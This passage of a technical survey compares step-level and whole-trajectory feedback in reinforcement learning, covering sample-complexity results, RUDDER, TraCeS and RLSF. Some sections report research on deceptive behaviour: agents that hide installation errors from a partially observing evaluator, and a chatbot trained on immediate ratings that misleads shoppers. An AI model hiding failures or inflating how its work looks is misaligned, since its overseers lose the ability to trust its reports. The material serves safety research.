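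If the penalty comes at the leak instead, step-by-step backups carry it back to the weld only if the states in between record which setting the robot used. A learner that credits each action with all the reward that followed it doesn't need this record, although its estimates are noisier. Learning from complete runs therefore has an advantage when the state is incomplete, and it can still use step rewards.

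Delayed labels also reflect luck. One slow weld in a hundred cracks anyway, and the inspector will give it the same −100 as a careless one. The labels are still right on average, provided that the inspector also follows up the welds that held.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied when the label was given, but each label still covered a whole conversation. They trained two versions of a language model to act as a shopping chatbot, advising customers who couldn't see the products' features. Another language model played the customer and judged each conversation. For one version, it judged as soon as the customer had decided what to buy. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed.

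Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person rated the service twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

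True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The regret rate is based on whether buyers kept or returned what they bought. Customers rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, so no one could have told from these immediate ratings that one chatbot was misleading people.

Liang and colleagues attribute the result to who makes the forecast. A customer who rates the service immediately has to predict whether the product will suit them, and the chatbot can raise the rating by making that prediction too optimistic. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. Simulation also avoids waiting for the real outcome, but it worked here because a table of product features determined that outcome. Simulation would not reveal a cracked weld unless the simulator modelled how welds crack.

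Outcome-based labels can also bring back the multi-step reward hacking that MONA prevents by keeping outcomes out of its approval.

### When the ending looks fine

Suppose running a red light causes a crash once in 50 times. A judge who sees only the ending will label 49 of those 50 runs "safe". A step judge who can see the light marks the mistake every time, and so does a trajectory judge who reads the whole run. The first judge therefore misses the mistake because of looking only at the ending.

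*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares feedback on the final answer with feedback on the steps when a language model solves primary-school maths problems. It reports both the share of wrong answers and the "trace error", which is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step.

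One such solution calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the correct answer, 12. Training on final answers rewards this solution as much as a sound one.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
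| Final answers only, with an outcome-trained scorer choosing among attempts | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning from the outcome-trained scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Worked solutions, then learning from the outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Worked solutions, then learning from a step-trained scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows support the usual lesson. Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many correct answers as training on worked solutions, and it needed only a few tokens of labelling per problem instead of hundreds, but more of the correct answers rested on bad steps. The trace error rates are noisy, though. The rate for the first row is 7.9% if both human raters must agree that there is an error and 31.7% if one rater is enough.

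The outcome-trained scorer is a language model trained on labels like those for the untraced leak. Every step of a solution carried the same label, which recorded whether the final answer was right. The scorer agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the scorer found it easier to recognise a valid step than to work out the answer. A model fitted to many runs can learn a good deal about individual steps, even though copying the verdict onto every step of a single run adds no information about that run.

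This may be unusually easy in maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to differ more in other fields, where bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. Their step judges also saw a reference solution, and had to mark any step after which the model could no longer reach the right answer without undoing that step. Their labels were therefore partly forward-looking and relied on knowledge that a judge of an unsolved problem wouldn't have.

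Later work found a sharper split between the quality of a model's answers and the accuracy of its reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught language models to choose chess moves and explain them. A chess engine could check each claim in the explanation, including the estimated chance of winning after a move. When they rewarded one model (Qwen3-8B) only for the final move, it found the best move in 53.4% of positions, up from 21.2%. But its average error in estimating the chance of winning grew from 31 to 45 percentage points. It also chose the move it had rated highest in only 72.1% of positions, down from 96.1%.

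When Kim and colleagues also rewarded correct claims, the model found the best move about as often (53.6%), but its average error fell to 22 points and its consistency rose to 97.8%. They report the same pattern on the maths problems that Uesato and colleagues used. In these tests, checking the steps did not reduce accuracy, though few fields have a checker as reliable as a chess engine.

Outcome labels seem to work better for training a model to check solutions than for training one to produce them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to judge whether a finished solution has the right answer, and argues that rewarding correct verdicts also improves its checking of individual steps. A checker that finds the faulty step is more likely to reach the right verdict, but a solver gets full reward for any solution with the right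 answer, even if one of its steps contains an error such as "2 days in a day".

### Evaluators who see only part of the run

Designers who fit a reward to people's choices between runs usually assume that those people saw everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the agent sees the full state but the human evaluator sees only part of it. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and tends to choose the run with the higher expected return under that belief. The agent therefore learns to produce runs that look good to the evaluator.

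In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The agent can attempt a difficult installation openly, skip it, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. A successful installation looks the same in the log with or without that command. If the log doesn't mention the software, the agent may have skipped it or hidden a failure.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all installation attempts succeed, and that a success is worth +10, a visible failure −8, a hidden failure −12 and skipping the installation 0. An attempt that leaves errors visible is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = +1, and one that hides them is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1. But if the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or a skipped installation, they will score it at −6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = +2, so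 the agent learns to hide them.

With these numbers, hiding loses 2 points of true value, but the evaluator overrates it by 3. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The agent makes the evaluator overestimate its runs more than the best policy would, and so looks better than that policy. In a second failure, overjustification, the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimation but does worse on the true objective as a result. For example, an evaluator may prefer short logs but suspect that silence means the agent skipped the work, so the agent prints a long log to show that it didn't. Lang and colleagues prove that when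 the true state fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must commit at least one of these failures.

The evaluator in the installation example makes an error because they are wrong about how the agent behaves. Someone who knew that this agent always tried the installation and hid its errors would read a silent log as a failure and score it −12. Hiding would then appear worth −1, its true value.

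A designer could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by modelling the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues ask how much such a model could recover about the returns from unlimited comparisons. When evaluators see everything, comparisons of whole runs determine the return of every run up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. The same totals can be split among the steps in different ways, as at the fork, but this is harmless for an agent that maximises the total.

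When evaluators see only part of each run, their choices can fit more than one set of returns. Suppose an evaluator reads in the log that the installation succeeded, and thinks it equally likely that the agent ran it openly or with errors hidden. If both kinds of success are worth +10, the average is +10. The average is also +10 if an open success is worth 0 and a hidden one +20. The evaluator makes the same choices in both cases, but in the second the best policy is to hide errors. Reading the complete log doesn't resolve the ambiguity, and rating it line by line wouldn't either, because the line that reports success is the same whether or not the agent hid errors.

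Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly, in four variants of the software examples. Ordinary training produced the wrong policy in all four. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account produced the right policy in three and failed in the fourth because of this kind of ambiguity. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the returns were ambiguous there too.

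Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with. People also don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. *When Your AIs Deceive You* therefore suggests modelling what evaluators expect about the features they care about, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formalises that idea.

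Another option is to give evaluators a full view of some runs and combine those judgements with cheaper ones based on partial views. In the installation example, the evaluator would only need to see the command that the agent ran.

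## How much more data does one label per trajectory require?

If the state is Markov, the labeller sees everything that matters, and a run's label is the sum of its step rewards, then the label adds no information to the step rewards and can only make credit assignment harder. When the learner gets only these totals, the extra data it needs usually grows as a modest power of the run's length. It can grow exponentially when the useful part of the step rewards can't be recovered from the total, or when a run counts as good only if every step succeeds.

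### The update rule

An agent's update rule turns the rewards from a run into new value estimates. A designer can choose this rule independently of feedback granularity and the planning horizon.

Suppose the fork has a 50-step corridor, γ = 1, and all estimates start at 0. The agent uses the step-by-step rule described earlier, called one-step temporal-difference (TD) learning. It replaces each estimate with the reward plus the next state's estimate, updating the states in the order it visited them. After the first run, the only estimate in the corridor that has changed is the last step's, which is now −100, because every other corridor state led to one whose estimate was still 0. After the second run, the estimate for the step before it is also −100. The penalty moves back one state per run and reaches the fork on run 51. Until then, the agent's estimate for the turn reflects the +1 reward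 but not the penalty.

A Monte Carlo update is made after the run ends and moves each estimate towards the sum of the rewards that followed. After a single run, it sets the estimate for the risky turn to 1 − 100 = −99. Both agents received the same step rewards and had the same γ. The TD agent could have done equally well by updating its states in reverse order. Replacing the step rewards with a total of −99 at the end would not have helped the TD agent, because the total would also have moved back only one state per run.

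Most learners move their estimates only part of the way toward each new target. With a learning rate of 0.1, one Monte Carlo update takes the estimate for the turn to −9.9, while forward TD learning needs roughly 370 runs to bring it below 0. If the agent instead takes a plain average of all its targets, the early zeros count so heavily that even in a 10-step corridor, the penalty's effect at the fork takes tens of thousands of runs to reach half its full size. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) states that the number of TD updates needed can grow exponentially with the delay. Someone who watched such an agent for a few hundred runs could easily conclude that step rewards cannot warn of distant hazards.

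The weakness of Monte Carlo updates is noise. If each of the 50 corridor steps also adds or removes 1 point at random, the total has a standard deviation of about 7 points across runs. Estimating the value of the first corridor step with a standard error of half a point then takes 200 runs. A TD target contains only one step of that noise, so 4 runs would be enough if the estimate for the next state were already accurate.

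Eligibility traces are a compromise in which the agent keeps a fading record of the states it has visited and shares each new correction among them. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) describes GRPO-λ, a method that uses such traces to carry a final reward back through a trajectory.

### Moving the penalty to the turn

RUDDER goes further and changes the rewards themselves. It trains a network to read a run one step at a time and to predict the final return at every step. Each step then receives, as its new reward, the change in the prediction. If the predictions are perfect, the new reward for step t is

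Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where Q is the value of an action under the agent's current policy and the original rewards.

In the corridor, a good predictor predicts −99 as soon as the agent makes the turn. Later events don't change this prediction, so the turn receives the whole −99 and every later step receives 0. Even an agent with γ = 0 would now avoid the turn.

These new rewards are forward-looking labels, but a program computed them from whole-run totals. They avoid counting repeated forecasts more than once, because each step gets only the change in the forecast and the changes add up to the original total. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing a run's total in this way leaves the best policies unchanged, so a poor redistribution only slows learning.

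However, the last corridor state always comes just before the loss, so a network could predict the return perfectly from that state without using the turn. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. They train the network to make a prediction at every step, which encourages it to detect the danger early.

On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than Monte Carlo methods and exponentially faster than TD learning with eligibility traces. It also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in those with delayed rewards.

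Later methods divide the total differently. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that fits step rewards that add up to the total, one that gives every step an equal share, and one that fits the total using a random subset of steps. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's idea to segments of a language model's written reasoning. Estimating each segment's value by sampling would be too slow for training, and using fewer segments would make the credit coarser.

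### Recovering step rewards from totals

The minimum number of totals a learner needs depends partly on whether it can choose its own runs. In offline learning, it has to work with a fixed collection.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study offline learning in which each run has only a total. They start with a class of candidate reward functions and choose the one whose step rewards come closest to the recorded totals, by minimising

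Σ [r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R]².

H is the number of steps in a run, R is its recorded total, and the outer sum is over the runs. The method fits the rewards on half the data and fills in the missing step rewards in the other half. The result can then be passed to any offline algorithm that expects step rewards.

The learned policy will produce different runs from the recorded ones, so researchers use a coverage ratio to describe how well the data cover the new runs. State-action coverage is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the learned policy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded policy did. Trajectory coverage is the same measure for complete runs.

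The trajectory ratio can be far larger than the state-action ratio. Suppose a run consists of H choices between two buttons, and whoever collected the data tossed a fair coin to make each choice. A new policy that always presses a particular button at each step does so with probability 1 instead of 1/2, so its state-action ratio is 2 for any H. But its exact sequence of presses appears in the data only once every 2^H runs on average, so its trajectory ratio is 2^H, or about a billion for 30 steps.

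Jia and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is enough for learning from whole-run labels, even though such labels seem to call for trajectory coverage. Suppose the fitted rewards give the right total for every run that the recorded policy can produce. Since the state is Markov, any beginning that reaches a state can be followed by any ending that leaves it. If two beginnings that reach the same state had different errors, the same ending could not cancel both, and one of the totals would be wrong. All beginnings that reach a state therefore have the same error, so the totals stay right when a new policy joins the beginning of one run to the end of another.

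The step rewards may still be wrong, as they are at the fork, but this doesn't affect an agent that adds up all the rewards.

For n runs, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|𝓡|/δ) / n),

where C is the state-action ratio, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. To keep the error below ε, n has to grow as H³/ε². The offline algorithm then adds its own error.

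Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome labels do worse than step labels in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than a fundamental lack of information. This is reasonable within their assumptions, but "polynomial in H" can still mean much more data. For H = 100, H³ is a million, although an upper bound can overstate what a learner needs. The proof also assumes that one of the candidate reward functions is correct. In the gas example, no function of position alone is correct, and more totals would not change that.

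### The extra factor of H

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) present an algorithm that fits the step rewards and the value function together and uses cautious estimates where data are thin. With good coverage, it needs about H⁴/ε² runs to find a policy within ε of the best. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. For step labels, they cite a lower bound of order H³/ε².

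These figures use a different scale from those of Jia and colleagues, who assume that a run's total reward lies between 0 and 1. Ren and Xie let each step earn up to 1, so the total can reach H, and an error of ε is a smaller share of it. Dividing Ren and Xie's rewards by H makes the scales match. The table below leaves out logarithms and the factors for coverage and the size of the reward class.

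| Result | Runs on the paper's own scale | Runs if totals lie between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues: enough for fitting rewards to totals | H³/ε² | H³/ε² |
| Ren and Xie: enough, and necessary, with totals | H⁴/ε² | H²/ε² |
| Lower bound for step labels | H³/ε² | H/ε² |

The comparison is not exact, because the first row also allows a single step to earn the whole reward and the rescaled version of the second row doesn't.

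The proof that H⁴/ε² runs are necessary uses the row of buttons. At each step, one button has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the recorded policy chose between them at random. The learner sees only one noisy label per run, either H or 0, whose average is the run's expected total reward. Pressing the better button at one step therefore raises the chance of the label H by only Δ/H. Detecting a change of size x in a coin's chance of heads takes on the order of 1/x² tosses, so the learner needs about H²/Δ² runs. Choosing the worse button at every step would lose HΔ in total. Setting this loss equal to ε gives Δ = ε/H, so the number of runs needed is about H⁴/ε².

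This example requires no exploration or knowledge of how the environment works, because both buttons always lead to the next step. Ren and Xie therefore attribute the extra factor of H to combining H rewards into one label.

By the same reasoning, if each step of this button task had its own noisy label, pressing the better button would change that label's odds by Δ, and H²/ε² runs would be enough. Totals therefore require H² times as many runs as step labels on this task. The H³/ε² bound comes from other tasks, where step labels are harder to use.

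Much of the extra data is also needed because the labels are noisy. If each label were the exact total, every run would give one linear equation in the unknown step rewards. Slightly more than H random runs would usually be enough to tell which button is better at each step, however small Δ was. Exact step labels would need even fewer runs, but both numbers would be small. The H⁴/ε² figure therefore applies to noisy totals, such as an overall score from a judge who is right only on average.

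Ren and Xie extend their method to comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two runs, and report the same main dependence on H "up to preference-model constants". These constants can be large. In the standard preference model, the judge almost always picks the better run when the returns are far apart, so the choice reveals little about the size of the gap. If the judge's sensitivity stays fixed while returns range from 0 to H, one of the constants grows exponentially with H, but it stays moderate if sensitivity falls as runs get longer. The constant is part of an upper bound, so comparisons may work better in practice than the formula suggests.

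### An exponential gap after only two steps

In online learning, the agent chooses what to try next. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from each run's total reward. When totals lie between 0 and 1, it needs about H³/ε² runs, multiplied by roughly the logarithm of the number of candidate reward and value functions and by coverability, which measures how well the best possible dataset could cover every policy the agent might use. This is within about a factor of H of the number of runs a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

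They also construct a task with only two steps in which totals are exponentially worse. The agent has to find a hidden target v among N arrows of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. It chooses an arrow a, and its choice becomes the next state. Let ⟨a, v⟩ measure how closely the chosen arrow points in the direction of the target, with 1 for a perfect match. The average rewards are

first step: ⅓ [bonus + ⟨a, v⟩ + 1]

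second step: ⅓ [1 − ⟨a, v⟩]

Any two different arrows have a similarity of at most 2/3. The bonus is 1/3 if the agent picks the target and 0 otherwise.

With step rewards, each run gives the agent information about which direction to search in, because the second reward falls as the choice gets closer to the target. The agent can find a policy within ε of the best in about d²/ε² runs.

Adding the rewards cancels ⟨a, v⟩. The average total is 2/3 for every wrong arrow and 7/9 for the target, so even noiseless labels wouldn't show how close a wrong guess was. An agent that sees only totals has to test the arrows more or less one at a time, and the number of arrows, N, can grow exponentially with the dimension, d. In 100 dimensions, the construction allows over 600 million arrows.

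This doesn't contradict the positive results. If a dataset covers all N arrows equally, an agent that always chooses one arrow does so N times as often as the dataset, so both coverage and coverability are poor. With step rewards, the agent can still learn about arrows it hasn't tried, because the reward has a simple structure. Summing the rewards into one total destroys that structure. Delay doesn't cause the gap, since the second reward arrives one step after the first.

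Chen and colleagues also show that an online agent can get stuck if it fits rewards first and plans afterwards. In their example, the first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for action A and 0.19 for action B. Suppose the agent also considers a false explanation, in which the first step earns 0 and the second earns 0.38 for A and 0.39 for B. Both explanations give a total of 0.39 for B. If the agent tries B first and adopts the false explanation, it expects A to be worse, so it never tries A and never discovers its mistake. A label on the first step would rule out the false explanation. With totals alone, their algorithm avoids the problem by fitting rewards and values together and favouring combinations that predict a high return.

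### When every step has to succeed

Many safety rules don't allow a good step to make up for a bad one. If a run is acceptable only when no step violates a rule, its label is the product of its step results (1 for a success, 0 for a violation), so one violation makes the label 0.

A learner with step labels and a long planning horizon can handle this objective. Ren and Xie's version of the backup multiplies instead of adding:

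Q(s, a) = r(s, a) × V(s′),

with V = 1 at the end of the run and an average over the possible next states s′. The result is the probability of getting from here to the end without a violation. A rule about the whole run therefore doesn't require a label on the whole run.

Learning from the product alone can be practically impossible. Ren and Xie return to the row of buttons, but now exactly one button is right at each step, and a run succeeds only if all H choices are right. The recorded policy chose at random, so only one run in 2^H succeeds, or about one in a million for 20 steps.

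A run looks the same under two possible combinations unless it matches one of them, and the chance of that is 2 in 2^H. After n runs, the probability that the data distinguish them is therefore at most n × 2^(1−H). Ren and Xie use this to show that with 2^(H−2) runs or fewer, every learner has some combination for which its expected success rate is at least 12.5 percentage points below perfect. For 30 steps, 2^(H−2) is about 268 million runs.

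With step labels, one run is enough to find the right button at every step. Each label shows whether the agent pressed the right button, and if it didn't, the other button must be right. A count of the wrong choices in each run would also make the problem manageable, because each run gives another linear equation. The difficulty comes from recording only whether the run contained any mistake.

State-action coverage is still excellent here, with a ratio of 2. The argument about joining different runs fails because the label is no longer a sum. Once one step has failed, the label is 0 whatever happens at the other steps. Letting the agent choose its own runs would barely help, since each failed attempt rules out only one combination.

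Ren and Xie also identify conditions under which products and other nonlinear labels remain learnable. One of their measures compares how much two candidate reward functions differ at individual steps with how much they differ in the final label. If noticeable differences at individual steps always produce noticeable differences in the label, and the backup also preserves them, the required number of runs again grows only polynomially with H. The random button-presser violates this condition because it almost never gets far enough for the last buttons to affect the label.

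### Labels from agents that are already fairly safe

The 2^H result depends on data in which almost every run fails, but safety training often starts from an agent that behaves acceptably most of the time. The following calculation, which isn't from Ren and Xie, shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a violation, independently of the others, and a run lasts 100 steps. The chance of a run without any violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The information in a yes-or-no label, measured in bits, is

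−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of "safe". It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. With p = 0.37, it is about 0.95 bits, so the trajectory label is almost as informative as a yes-or-no label can be.

| Chance of a violation per step | Runs with no violation | Bits in one trajectory label | Bits in 100 step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Practically none | Practically 0 | 100 |
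| 10% | 0.003% | 0.0004 | 47 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At 1%, the step labels carry about 8.5 times as much information because they also show where each violation happened. This advantage is far smaller than a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

The lock shows the same change. If the recorded policy pressed the right button 99% of the time, 37% of its 100-step runs would open the lock. One success reveals the whole combination, so the learner would need about three runs on average.

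In real tasks, unlike the lock, an agent can survive a risky action by luck. Comparing many runs can still expose a dangerous action. If an action always causes a violation and the other steps are as safe as in the 1% row, every run that includes the action is unsafe, compared with 63% of other runs. If the action were harmless, ten runs that included it would all be unsafe only about 1% of the time. With hundreds of actions to check, the learner would need more runs to avoid false alarms. It would also need runs in which suspicious actions occur separately, to tell which of them was responsible.

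The bit counts are upper limits on what can be learned from the labels, since some of the variation between runs is due to chance. They also assume that a run continues after a violation. In many robot tasks, a fall ends the run, so a label on the whole run also shows at which step the failure happened, although the cause of the failure may be many steps earlier.

In the last row of the table, step labels carry less than twice as much information as the trajectory label, because there is rarely a violation to locate. Both kinds of label carry very little, because the learner has to wait for the rare runs that contain a violation.

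## When is labelling whole trajectories the better use of effort?

Step labels usually carry more information than a single label for the whole trajectory, but labelling whole trajectories is the better use of effort when judging every step would take far too long, when judges can't agree on which step went wrong, or when nobody can specify how heavily to penalize a step. Most methods that learn from whole-trajectory labels then convert them into step penalties and plan with those.

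### Why step labels can be expensive or unreliable

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of how coding agents fail, covers 1,794 trajectories with more than 63,000 steps. Labelling every step would therefore take about 35 times as many judgements as labelling every trajectory. The researchers considered manual annotation alone "prohibitively expensive", so a language model drafted the labels and two people reviewed each failed trajectory.

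Labelling even a single step per run takes time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three people spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours identifying the decisive mistake in failed runs by teams of language-model agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) counts 184 runs in that dataset, so the work took about 27 minutes of labour per run. They spent some of this time on checks outside the record, such as visiting the websites an agent had used to see whether the missing information was there. They were still unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

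People seem to agree more readily on whether a run failed than on where it failed. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical error in each failed run, and their agreement on a set of software tasks was 66.7%. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether an agent had completed its computer task, and they agreed on 89–99% of runs, depending on the agent. The tasks were different and a yes-or-no question produces more agreement by chance, so the size of the gap means little.

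Labellers sometimes disagree because they define the error differently. At the fork, one might mark the turn and another the last step of the corridor, and both answers are reasonable. The annotators for *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* therefore marked the root cause and the first visible sign of failure separately.

Sometimes nobody knows what penalty a step should get. *TraCeS* gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but the same manoeuvre may be fine at low speed and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A person can judge the drive without being able to write a rule for it. They could also judge each second in context, so the example mainly supports asking people instead of writing a formula. It supports labelling whole trajectories when the limit applies to a total over the drive and no single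 second is unacceptable on its own.

### Finding the first violation with ten questions

Suppose a robot breaks a vase during a run of 1,024 steps. Someone who labels every step may have to give 1,024 labels. They can instead label prefixes, which are parts of the run that begin at the start. If the vase was broken by step 512, it broke somewhere in steps 1–512, and otherwise in steps 513–1,024. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers find the exact step (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

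A safe run needs only one verdict, because if the vase is intact at the end, it was intact at every earlier step. With 1,000 runs, 100 of them unsafe, the labeller gives 1,000 final verdicts and then 1,000 more to locate the violations, ten for each unsafe run. Labelling every step would take about a million verdicts.

Bisection saves effort only if the labeller can check a prefix quickly. In the vase example, one frame of video is enough. If the labeller has to watch the run in order, for example to see whether the robot ever entered a forbidden room, they will see the violation when it happens, so bisection saves no effort.

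Bisection also depends on accurate answers. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, all ten are right in only 60% of cases. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to about 93%, but requires 30 answers. Bisection is also reliable only if the violation is irreversible. A delivery robot can fall behind schedule, catch up and fall behind again, so bisection might miss the first delay.

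In the corridor, bisection would find the last step rather than the turn. A judge who knows the corridor could instead say whether the loss is already unavoidable at the end of each prefix. Once the loss is unavoidable it stays that way, so bisection would then find the turn with ten answers, but each answer would require the judge to predict what happens after the prefix.

### TraCeS: from verdicts to step costs

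Siow Meng Low, Ze Gong and Akshat Kumar designed *TraCeS* for cases where the agent knows neither the cost of each step nor the limit on total cost. It learns from labels on whole trajectories or their prefixes, with 1 meaning that no violation has occurred yet and 0 meaning that one has. They assume that violations are irreversible, so once the label is 0 it stays 0. If the 20-step prefix is labelled 1 and the 40-step prefix is labelled 0, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

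A neural network reads the run and estimates the probability that no violation has occurred so far. As in Low and Kumar's earlier method, this probability is a product:

P(no violation by step T) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here pₜ is the factor by which step t changes the estimate, and it is never above 1, so the estimate can never rise. Suppose the estimates after four steps are 0.98, 0.98, 0.49 and 0.49, which makes the factors 0.98, 1, 0.5 and 1. The third step gets most of the blame, and the fourth gets none, although it belongs to a run that may already be unsafe.

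Training compares the estimate P for each labelled prefix with its label y, using the cross-entropy loss:

−y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P)

An estimate of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.3 if it is 0. Training reduces the loss by lowering the factors of steps that occur mostly in rejected runs. Steps that are equally common in accepted and rejected runs keep factors near 1.

Each factor then becomes a step cost, −log pₜ. In the example, the third step costs 0.69. The designer chooses the share d of runs that must be acceptable, which was 0.9 in the main experiments, and the agent has to satisfy

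E[−log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log p_T] ≤ −log d.

With d = 0.9, the limit is 0.105. If the network's estimates are right, any policy that meets this limit produces acceptable runs at least 90% of the time. The constraint is conservative, because it also rules out some policies that reach 90%. For example, suppose 95% of a policy's runs have an estimated probability of 1 and the rest have 0.01. The average is about 0.95, above the required 0.9, but the expected cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit.

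The rest is ordinary constrained reinforcement learning with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that gives costs more weight while the policy exceeds its cost limit and less when it doesn't. A value function with γ = 0.99 carries the learned costs back to earlier decisions. The agent therefore plans over a long horizon using step costs learned from labels on whole runs or prefixes.

Low, Gong and Kumar describe their costs as "control-relevant safety surrogates" and don't claim to recover the true costs. No method could recover those from verdicts alone, since doubling every cost and the limit, for example, would leave every verdict unchanged.

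As the policy changes, the researchers label more runs, choosing those whose estimated total cost is most uncertain, and retrain the network. The policy and the cost value function again receive the network's summary of earlier steps, which lets the agent behave differently as it approaches a cumulative limit.

### How well TraCeS works

The team tested it on 12 simulated tasks. Four robots had to keep to a speed limit for 1,000 steps, four had to circle without leaving a boundary for 500 steps, and four had to run between boundaries for 100 to 200 steps. A hidden cost of 0 or 1 per step determined the verdicts, with a limit of 25 per run.

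One set of baselines received the true costs and the limit, while RLSF received only the limit. C-T, a simple baseline, received neither and fitted both a memoryless step cost and a limit to the same kind of verdicts.

TraCeS kept its average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, and C-T did so on five. PPO-Lagrangian did so on only seven even with the true costs, so some of the failures come from optimisation rather than missing information. RLSF stayed within the limit on seven of the eight tasks where the team could run it, but TraCeS earned more reward on six of those eight.

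TraCeS used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs per task, not counting those used for pretraining, and C-T used 6,000 or 12,000. However, each labelled run had a verdict every 5 or 20 steps, so a 1,000-step run labelled every 20 steps had 50 verdicts. Because the label changes only once in a run, a person could determine all 50 by giving at most seven: the final verdict and up to six more by bisection.

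Further tests used fewer, noisier or sparser labels:

| Labels for TraCeS | Tasks tested | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs | 12 | 12 |
| 1,000 runs, 5% or 10% of labels wrong | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000 runs, 20% of labels wrong | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 runs, a verdict every 100 steps | 4 | 2 |
| 5,000 runs, a verdict only at the end | 4 | 2 |

With 1,000 labelled runs, C-T stayed within the limit on only two of the 12 tasks. The paper describes TraCeS as robust to moderate noise, but on one task, the hopper, the average cost exceeded the limit at every noise level above zero. In the last row, the purest case of trajectory labelling, the cheetah's average cost was 50.8, twice the limit. Good results therefore seem to depend heavily on verdicts given during the run.

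The main results are also average costs, not the share of acceptable runs that d is meant to control. On one task the average was 24.7, close enough to the limit of 25 that many individual runs could have exceeded it.

In a small human study, a person watched the simulated cheetah and marked runs in which it fell within 150 steps. Each method learned from 100 labelled runs in each of three training sessions, with no other reward. Out of 30 test runs per method, the cheetah stayed upright in 20 with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with C-T. TraCeS's five-run lead over RLSF could easily be chance.

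TraCeS and C-T both save labelling by learning from verdicts. The advantage of TraCeS over C-T could come from its memory, its product formula or its choice of runs to label, and the main comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### RLSF: copying the verdict onto every step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, by Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, introduces RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback). It assumes that the limit is known and that each state-action pair is safe or unsafe by itself. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step.

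Over a long segment, a product of step probabilities shrinks towards 0 and makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore copy the segment's label onto every step and train a classifier on the result. With enough data, its estimate that a step is safe approaches

visits in safe segments / all labelled visits.

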